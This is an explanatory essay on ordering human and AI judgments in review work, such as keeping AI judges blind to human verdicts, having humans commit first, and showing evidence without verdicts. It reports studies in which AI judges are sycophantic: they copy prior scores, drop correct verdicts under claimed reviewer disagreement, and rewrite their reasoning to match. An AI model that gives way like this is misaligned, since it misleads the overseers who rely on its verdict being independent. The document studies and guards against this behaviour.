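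Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained the prior score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which cut the share of texts that passed by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B's scores dropped by only 0.03, and Llama 3.1 8B's showed no clear change. On one creative text that the team examined closely, GPT-4.1's scores fell from 5 to the 4s, by almost the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Learning that the text had failed before may have been enough to lower the scores. However, the prior score always came with an attempt number, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

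A lower score may be correct, so the researchers also used 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns against rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge those. It corrected 21.6 per cent when it judged blind and 11.3 per cent when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. Showing the label therefore removed about half of the corrections, which are the reason for having a second judge. For the 219 items that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers deliberately put a wrong label in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent.

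They then tried two remedies, an instruction to reason step by step and a warning to disregard earlier verdicts.

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Classifier's errors corrected: blind | Same, wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other 219 items: blind | Same, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Disregard earlier verdicts | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

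The warning prevented any measurable loss on the 219 items but not on the 222 items. GPT-4.1 corrected more errors overall when it reasoned step by step, but the wrong label still reduced its corrections by 32, compared with 23 under the standard prompt. In a separate test on one summary, the prior score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1 corrected the most errors when it reasoned step by step without the wrong label, so neither instruction is a good substitute for deleting the label.

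These results are limited because the experiment used only twenty texts. The prior scores were all below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test the effect of flattering ones. The models are well behind the best now available. The prompt also didn't state that the earlier score came from a person.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tests an influence closer to that of a human verdict. Six AI judges rated the same answers twice, once without comments and once with comments that the prompt attributed to six named people. The comments raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so a company can't correct for the influence by adding a fixed amount to every AI score.

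### Why AI judges give way

One likely cause is *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Everett and colleagues point out that people may rate agreement more highly, which teaches the model to agree. Sycophancy explains the copied diagnoses better than the effect of a stray score with no author, which anchoring alone may explain.

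Newer models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote more than 11,000 prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim without adding new evidence. They estimated how strongly the replies of 18 models supported each claim. A model scores 0 if its replies ignore the user's belief and 100 if they shift as much as the user's belief does, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When the user was mainly asking a question, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. When the user assigned a task that took a doubtful claim for granted, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and GLM-5.2 scored 70.

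Suppose a model gives a chatbot's answer a 50 per cent chance of being sound when the reviewer seems undecided. If the reviewer seems 90 per cent sure the answer is sound, a model with a score of 19 would raise its estimate to 60 per cent, and one with a score of 70 would raise it to 82 per cent. Because checking an answer is a task, the higher scores may better indicate how AI judges would behave, although the study did not test judging itself.

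*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, did test it. The researchers asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for verdicts on borderline material, such as whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe, and then challenged the verdicts. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. Claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict changed about 27 per cent immediately, more than any other opening challenge. Where the researchers knew the right answer, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from it.

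That last figure needs careful reading because the challenges always opposed whatever the judge had said. A judge that was usually right and gave way at random would therefore also lose more correct verdicts than it gained. The judges may simply have been poor at telling a good objection from an empty one. The researchers also chose hard cases. When they checked one ordinary sample, the share of verdicts that changed under the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. Still, an AI judge that reads "the reviewer marked this unsound" faces much the same pressure.

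Reading the AI's reasoning is unlikely to reveal the problem. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about images, including pathology slides, that the models had answered correctly on their own, and added a wrong answer from the user. Simply stating the wrong answer changed between 31 and 79 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and worked better on most models than claims of authority or consensus. The reasoning often changed along with the answer. Restoring the reasoning that a model had produced without pressure made 79 per cent of the lost answers on mathematical problems correct again. A manager who reads the altered reasoning may mistake it for an independent argument for the reviewer's view.

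### How to blind an AI judge

Since instructions are unreliable, the safest method is to control what the AI judge can read. In the bridge case, the company could divide the material like this:

| Give to the AI judge | Keep from it |
|---|---|
| The user's question and the chatbot's answer, "1931" | The reviewer's verdict, "unsound" |
| "A newspaper from May 1932 reports the opening" | "I think this date is wrong" |
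| The rules for marking answers | Earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes that the answer is a revision |
| Access to the web or an archive | Access to the reviewer's notes and other judges' verdicts |

Every case should start in a fresh context, meaning a new session with no earlier conversation and no stored memory of the reviewer. Software should do this automatically. Everett and colleagues told their physicians to open a new conversation for each case, and some forgot.

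The AI judge can see the reviewer's factual observations, because without them it would be judging a different case. The observations should be as close to the raw facts as possible. In the diagnosis trial, one patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold for a fever, and the AI wrote that the patient had a fever. A physician who passes on "fever" instead of the reading could cause the same mistake. Observations can also reveal the verdict, since a reviewer who has decided that the date is wrong may report only the evidence against it. The company can reduce this risk by passing on every source the reviewer opened, or by collecting observations before the reviewer reaches a verdict.

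The wording of the request also matters. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models posts in which people described how they had behaved in a conflict. When the prompt asked the model to comment on an unnamed narrator, it often judged that the narrator had acted wrongly. When the same post came as a message from the user, 28 to 46 per cent of those critical judgments disappeared. Some of the difference may be because the user's message didn't ask for an evaluation. Even so, people can easily ask an AI judge to assess "this answer" without adding that they wrote it or have already approved it.

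The software should then save the AI's verdict, the time and the complete input before it combines the two judgments. The saved input lets an auditor confirm that the judge was blind, and Guerra and colleagues recommend that evaluations report what each judge saw. The AI can run after the reviewer, as long as its input excludes the reviewer's verdict.

If the company uses several AI judges, each needs its own context. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that when AI judges deliberated in three-judge panels without diversity, those in the minority switched sides about 25 per cent of the time, whether or not they had been right. Judges in the majority switched far less often. Separate contexts prevent this influence but don't remove the errors that models share anyway. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found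 an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. By the variance formula for *n* judges, those ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

### Adding the human's view in a second pass

An AI judge that never sees the human's verdict could miss something useful, because the physician may have examined the patient and the reviewer may know a lot about bridges. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of showing a model the human's view. The study tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then with an expert's list that included the right diagnosis, and then with a list that left it out. As in the earlier trial, the models were instructed to do their own analysis.

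The expert's list raised the share of AI lists containing the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the deficient list lowered it by 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. On the average figures, showing the AI the physician's list would make the AI more accurate overall if physicians' lists included the right diagnosis more than about 21 per cent of the time, since 20.4 × 0.21 roughly equals 5.4 × 0.79. Most physicians would presumably exceed that rate, so the objection looks strong.

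But the AI improves only in cases where the physician had already listed the right diagnosis, so anyone with both lists would have found it anyway. The losses come in cases where the physician had missed the diagnosis and only the AI's list could have supplied it. Showing the AI the physician's view therefore makes the AI more accurate, but makes it less likely that at least one of the lists includes the right diagnosis. The AI's agreement might still help a physician choose among several diagnoses, but only if the AI reached its view on its own.

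After saving the AI's blind verdict, the company can run a second pass. It shows the AI the reviewer's verdict and reasons, asks whether they change its assessment, and saves the reply as a separate record. For example, the AI judge rates "1931" sound, then reads the reviewer's note about an opening notice from 1932, checks the notice and changes its verdict to unsound. The company keeps both verdicts on file, along with the notice that led to the change.

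How informative a revised verdict is depends on the model. Lopez and colleagues also had simulated clinicians argue with the AI's chosen diagnosis. GPT-4o switched in 100 per cent of cases when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, and in 97 per cent when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so its switching was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27 per cent of cases when the clinician was right and 6 per cent when the clinician was wrong. A switch was therefore roughly four times as likely when the clinician was right, but the model also rejected most of the good arguments. For the models that conform most, the researchers recommend getting the AI's list before entering any human reasoning.

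They also found a simple way to make exposure safer. In tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, they added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. The models then recovered the diagnoses they had missed because of the deficient list, and they still benefited from the expert's list. A second pass could present the reviewer's view in the same tentative way.

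Some jobs, such as looking for gaps in a reviewer's argument, require the AI to see the human's verdict from the start. The AI's output is then a comment on the reviewer's judgment, and the company shouldn't count it as a second judgment of the case.

### What it costs

Blinding the AI takes little effort, since the company only has to leave a few fields out of the prompt. This shortens the prompt slightly, whereas the warning and the step-by-step instruction that Kapetanovic and colleagues tried increased the text processed per call by 6 and 18 per cent respectively. A second pass adds one more call to the model. If the reviewer's verdict slips into the prompt, the company can easily fix the mistake by discarding the output and running the AI judge again in a fresh context.

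Blinding a person is harder than blinding an AI. Someone who has seen the AI's verdict can't be made to forget it, and someone who has to judge before seeing it works without the AI's help at first. In the diagnosis trial, physicians took about one to one and a half minutes longer per case when they judged first. Blinding reviewers may still be worthwhile, because people anchor on AI verdicts too, but a company can blind its AI judge without first deciding whether to blind its reviewers.

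## Collecting the human's judgment before the AI's is shown

In the human-first order, a reviewer gives one verdict before seeing the AI's and another afterward. Experiments have mostly found little difference in final accuracy between this order and showing the AI's verdict from the start. The two orders differ more in which mistakes people make, and the reviewer's first verdict is sometimes better than the final one.

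### Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays

The most detailed comparison involving professionals is *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 study in which Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60 per cent. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight judged all 33 findings before seeing the AI's output and could then revise their answers. The researchers counted a finding as present if it had been reported by at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who labelled the X-ray earlier.

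| | AI-visible order | Human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, least disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, least disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Radiologist rated the AI useful on an X-ray | 36% | 17% |

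The flags seem to have influenced the radiologists who saw them from the start. The researchers compared findings just below and just above the 60 per cent threshold, which should look much alike on an X-ray. In the AI-visible group, radiologists reported 20 per cent of the findings that the AI scored at 55 to 59 per cent, and 48 per cent of those it scored at 60 to 65 per cent. In the human-first group, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. The effect came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67 and 65 per cent).

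The overall accuracy figures are not very informative, because only 7 per cent of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored about 93 per cent. Accuracy split by whether the AI was right is more useful, since it gives the *q*₁ and *q*₀ of Shi and colleagues. Seeing the AI's judgment first raised accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. If those differences are real, seeing the AI's judgment first makes radiologists more accurate overall whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, but it makes them worse at catching the AI's errors regardless of how often the AI is right. With only 19 participants, though, both differences could be due to chance.

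The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's made almost no use of the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5 per cent of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Keeping nearly all their blind answers preserved their independence, but it also meant that Mars would have gained little by showing them the AI's output.

### Mock trials with a wrong AI

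People without professional training can behave very differently. For *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness testimony. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and participants could rate it high, medium or low. The AI agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

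One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a personal judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group gave a personal judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. In the third case, these shares of participants gave the answer that the testimony supported:

| | AI-first group | Human-first group |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment, AI's rating off the screen | 37% (after seeing it) | 66% (before seeing it) |
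| Decision to confirm or modify the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |

Participants who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were right almost twice as often as those who had already seen it. But most of this advantage disappeared once they saw the rating, and the remaining gap, 43 per cent against 34, could easily be chance. Only 10 of the 74 people in the human-first group accepted the AI's rating, while 32 ended on "medium", so the AI's error mainly made people less confident in the testimony.

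A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. The AI was wrong in three cases, even though the researchers had removed the ambiguous testimony. On a scale from 0 to 100, blind judgments were about 10 points closer to what the testimony supported. After seeing the AI's judgments, 31 per cent of the human-first group got all three of the AI's wrong cases right, compared with 30 per cent of the AI-first group.

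Professional confidence may explain why the radiologists kept their answers and the mock jurors did not, but the screens also differed. After seeing the AI's answer, a radiologist who did nothing kept their own, whereas a mock juror had to confirm or modify the AI's. A company that wants people to reconsider without giving up their own answers too easily should therefore choose the default verdict on the second screen carefully.

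Both studies suggest keeping the blind verdict. If a company had stored only the final answers in the third mock trial, it would have lost many correct objections to the AI. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee examine any disagreement.

### Other comparisons of the two orders

In some earlier experiments, people who committed to a judgment first did slightly better. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's were the most accurate. *Who Goes First?* calls the gain marginal and adds that Fogliato and two other colleagues found no difference between the orders in a similar experiment. Part of any gain may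 come from practice, if seeing the algorithm's estimates for some defendants helps people judge the next ones.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing functions, designs that push people to think before they accept advice. They analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

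When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27 per cent with a forcing design and 49 per cent with no AI. But over all the questions, immediate suggestions and forcing designs led to about equal accuracy, at 56 and 57 per cent, compared with 42 per cent with no AI. These figures imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy from roughly 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Results did not differ significantly between answering first, clicking and waiting, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a pause.

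*First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of product reviews and found that they influenced people most when they came first and were negative. They had much less influence on people who had already read reviews by other users. Reading reviews gives people a basis for judging what the AI tells them, as recording a verdict does, though the two are not the same. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026), a research-in-progress paper presented at the European information systems conference ECIS, describes a laboratory experiment that compares AI-first and human-first orders, with and without warnings about the AI's accuracy. The experiment uses repeated forecasts in an aviation-inspired task, so it could show whether the effect of order changes as people get used to a fallible AI. The paper reports no results.

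### Why people follow the AI too much or too little

Seeing the AI's verdict first makes over-reliance more likely because the reviewer can treat it as the starting point and look only for reasons to change it. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This high agreement doesn't prove that officials are careless, since most ratings may be reasonable, but nobody can tell whether they are careless if they never record a separate view.

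Reviewers who commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's are more likely to under-rely on it, and may prefer defending their answer to reopening the case. *Who Goes First?* lists possible reasons, including the effort of returning to a completed task, reluctance to waste work already done, and the habit of looking for evidence that supports existing beliefs. It also cites research in which people regretted a decision more if they had reversed it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

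People's confidence in their first answer also affects whether they switch to the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles. They answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer after each of the last two steps. Each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. If that rate held across the scale, the odds for someone who started at 5 would be about a fifth of those for someone who started at 2 (0.58³ ≈ 0.2).

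These participants' confidence was a poor reason to resist the AI. On their own, they were right only 37 per cent of the time, yet their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5. The researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76 per cent, but they reached only 50 per cent after seeing its answers, so many were still rejecting good advice. The analysis of confidence was exploratory and the sample was small, but the result helps explain how writing down a confident mistake could make it harder to correct.

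Reviewers may not learn from experience how far to trust the AI, either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67 per cent of cases, the reported figure did not change. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the number, and a belief about an AI's general reliability is different from a verdict on one case. Still, a company shouldn't assume that feedback alone will correct a reviewer who trusts the AI too much or too little.

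### When following the AI is the sensible choice

The case for having people commit to a judgment first weakens as the AI improves. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that using information from a reliable source isn't a bias, even if the source is sometimes wrong. He discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice examples that supported this, but its accuracy in the main task was around 60 per cent. When the AI was wrong, workers who had it did worse than unaided workers, and the experimenters attributed this to anchoring.

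Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the AI because the experimenters had given them misleading evidence. He also points out that workers with the AI did better when it was right. The designs that led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations also led them to follow fewer correct ones. He thinks people more often depart too much from an algorithm's recommendation than too little. He cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

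The bridge company can calculate how strong this objection is. Suppose its AI judges 95 of 100 chatbot answers correctly, its reviewer judges 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 76 answers, only the AI on 19, only the reviewer on 4, and neither on 1. The AI is therefore right in 19 of their 23 disagreements, or 83 per cent. A reviewer who knew this should side with the AI every time, unless they had a special reason to be confident about a particular case. Always siding with the AI would raise the reviewer's final accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent. If the AI were only as accurate as the reviewer, each would be right in half of their disagreements, and the reviewer would have no reason to defer.

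Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same problem when they asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and showed them advice from GPT-5.1 from the start. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so their overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. Participants were right 62 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the advice, but would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always followed it.

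That ratio makes the participants look less discerning than they were. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so someone who overrode it at random would have introduced three errors for every one corrected. The participants overrode 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. The AI was wrong in 32 per cent of the trials where they overrode it and 22 per cent of those where they accepted it. Their objections were therefore a weak warning that the AI might be wrong, but a poor basis for the final answer. The experiment had no human-first group, so it didn't test whether blind objections would have been more informative.

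The same figures can also be used to defend blind judgment in oversight. If the bridge company's reviewer always sides with the AI, they catch none of the AI's 5 errors. If they judge blind, they object to 4 of those 5, along with 19 correct answers. Whether catching 4 errors justifies 19 false alarms depends on how much harm an error does and how easily the company can settle a disagreement. The extra checking may not be worthwhile for a wrong date for a bridge, but it may be for a missed tumour or dangerous instructions from a chatbot.

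The objection therefore applies when the reviewer's final verdict becomes the company's answer, but not when the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors. The company can get both benefits by recording the reviewer's blind verdict to detect disagreements, then letting the reviewer, the AI or someone else supply the answer.

### Experience and loss of skill

A reviewer's experience affects how much they gain or lose from seeing the AI's judgment first. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once without AI and once after looking at the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart. The AI produced at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

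Radiologists with less than a year of experience reading brain scans rated 63 per cent of the false-alarm sites as certainly normal when they worked alone, but only 23 per cent when they saw the AI's marks. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, a change that could be chance, and stayed at 63 per cent for the most experienced. But the AI also helped the least experienced group most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 per cent. The study had only three people in each group. It compared AI-first reading with no AI, so it didn't test the human-first order.

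Novices therefore benefit the most from the AI's help, but their agreement with the AI after seeing its judgment is the least informative. A hospital could ask them to record their own judgment first, then require them to consult the AI before anything affects a patient. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about tutoring. Novices trusted the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its errors. Experts sometimes rejected correct suggestions.

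Training may also help people decide when to change their answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), people first identified a military target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could reconsider. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm better matched how much trust its advice deserved. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it.

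People's skills can also fade if they rely on AI for long enough. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was observational, so differences between patients or other changes at the centres could account for some of the fall.

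Having reviewers judge first gives them regular practice at the whole task, which is a reason to do it even where the AI is more accurate. The colonoscopy study didn't test whether this practice prevents a loss of skill. Using AI doesn't always make people worse. Novices whom He and colleagues trained with AI were slightly more accurate when working without it than novices who had never used it. Doctors may lose practice at searching if they let the AI find the growths, but novices may learn by comparing their own readings with the AI's.

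### When committing becomes a formality

Requiring a first answer doesn't ensure that the reviewer thinks about it. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* had to estimate the likelihood of each finding on a slider that started at 0 per cent, and about three-quarters of the estimates stayed there. Some radiologists were probably certain that the finding was absent, while others may not have bothered to move the slider. The yes-or-no answers also started at "no", so we can't tell from the records whether a radiologist chose "no" or just left the button untouched.

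Placeholder answers are especially harmful if the company treats them as blind judgments. Suppose a reviewer marks every chatbot answer "sound" to reach the AI's verdict faster, and thinks about the case only after seeing that verdict. The record would suggest that the reviewer judged the case before seeing the AI's verdict. The placeholders would also match the AI's verdict whenever it was "sound", and the company could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

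Haste creates the same problem. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 participants for repeatedly choosing to replace ingredients that weren't on the plate. Online workers have less at stake than doctors, but any reviewer with a long queue has a reason to rush a verdict that they can change a moment later. To discourage this, a company can leave the answer fields blank, require a short reason and count the blind verdict when it assesses the reviewer's work. Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each car for at least 20 seconds before moving on. A minimum time prevents instant clicks, but reviewers can still look at something else while they wait.

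### What to reveal and what to record

After the reviewer commits to a judgment, the company has to decide whether to show the AI's verdict alone, the verdict with its reasons, or evidence without a verdict. The best choice seems to depend on whether the reviewer can check the reasons. In the three-stage puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent. Then seeing the explanation left accuracy at 49 per cent but made them more confident.

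The results were different when another 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions, and participants saw its answer from the start. Those who saw only the answer scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw the AI's written explanation scored 72.5 per cent. People who saw the explanation accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer. One likely reason is that readers can check each step of a written argument against the question, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern.

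Reasons can also persuade people without helping them recognise errors. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not detectably improve their ability to override wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasons led people to accept more of the AI's correct suggestions and more of its wrong ones. The bridge company could therefore show reviewers the AI's verdict first and its reasons second, and let them revise their answers after each. If reviewers abandon correct answers mainly after reading the reasons, the company will know that the reasons are the part of the display to change.

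Asking reviewers to rate their confidence in their first verdict helps the company decide which disagreements to examine. A reviewer who marks "1931" unsound at 95 per cent confidence has probably found a real flaw, while one at 55 per cent may be guessing. The company should check whether confident reviewers are right more often before relying on their ratings. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a fuller version of this procedure. Participants make a prediction and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, then read the AI's prediction and explanation. To show that they have read the explanation, they must identify the features the AI highlighted. They then give a final prediction and a second confidence rating.

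Finally, the software should lock the first verdict before it reveals the AI's, and save any revision separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why measuring reliance requires a judgment that the AI hasn't influenced. Without one, the company can't tell whether a reviewer who ends on the AI's wrong verdict gave up a correct one. If the first verdict matched the AI's, the record can't show whether the reviewer would have deferred. In the bridge case, the file might show that the reviewer marked "1931" unsound at 10:02, saw "sound, 90%" at 10:03 and changed the verdict to sound at 10:04. If the bridge turns out to have opened in 1932, the company can see that its reviewer caught the error but gave up the correct verdict after seeing the AI's.

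## Showing the human evidence without the AI's verdict

An AI judge's output usually contains both evidence and a verdict, and a company can show its reviewers only the evidence. In the bridge case, the reviewer would see the web pages and quotations the AI judge collected about the opening date, but not its rating of "sound, 90%". The AI does some of the searching, but the reviewer still has to reach a verdict alone.

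### Google DeepMind's test of ten displays

Jain and colleagues tested this idea with 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the truth. The AI judge was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Online workers with no special training in fact-checking were right 75.1 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

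People did better than the AI where its 50 runs disagreed most. On 280 sentences, no more than 62 per cent of the properly formatted runs gave the same verdict. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these, and the workers' majority vote on 71.3 per cent. Using the workers' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest produced about 30 more correct verdicts than using the AI alone, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

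They then asked whether the AI could help people with the very sentences on which it was least reliable. They divided workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

- the AI's search queries and results;
- the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence;
- six combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence score;
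- a "debate", with one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The most informative comparison is between three of the ten groups:

| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
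| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they gained little overall and caught fewer of its errors. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. In Shi and colleagues' notation, the quotations raised *q*₁ without lowering *q*₀.

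One explanation is that an AI can find good evidence but misread it. Suppose the AI judge finds the opening notice from 1932, wrongly decides that it concerns a different bridge, and rates "1931" as sound. A reviewer who sees only the notice may catch the error, but one who also reads the AI's reasoning has to notice and reject the misreading.

Among the other displays, a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. The verdict alone seemed to do some harm, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither the search results without selected quotations nor the debate made a measurable difference, and the researchers suspect that many workers ignored them. The debate was twice as long as the next longest display, and the AI that wrote it had not been trained to argue both sides.

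The evidence that verdicts and reasoning do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. When the AI was wrong, verdicts and reasoning significantly lowered accuracy (*p* < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons (*p* = 0.023), and it wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment was also too small to rule out that quotations lower accuracy by a few points when the AI is wrong.

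Workers over-relied on the AI even though the screens warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double workers' hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. Unaided workers then caught more of the AI's errors, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

### What happened when the workers improved

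The researchers collected more ratings with that display and took majority votes to see how much the quotations could improve the whole system. Using those votes for the 280 difficult sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the workers had no help. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

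A later round suggests that it does. Unaided workers from the same pool now averaged 82.7 per cent on all the sentences, up from 75.1, and 74.1 per cent on the 280 difficult ones. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Workers who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored only 70.0 per cent on the difficult sentences. When the researchers again used the workers' majority votes for the difficult sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy was 90.3 per cent with unaided workers, 90.5 per cent with quotations and 88.9 per cent with the full display.

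Experienced workers may find good evidence without help, so the AI's quotations add little, while its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. In the ten-group experiment, every display also made people slower than working without help, and showing only the search results slowed them most. A company with skilled reviewers might therefore do just as well by showing them nothing. A company that tests a display on beginners should test it again once they have experience.

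These results apply mainly to cases where the AI is unsure. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92 per cent of the time, so workers who followed its verdicts would usually have been right too. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than quotations alone when the AI was more confident. Hiding the verdict could therefore make reviewers less accurate on those cases, although it may still help them catch the AI's confident errors.

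### Revealing information in stages

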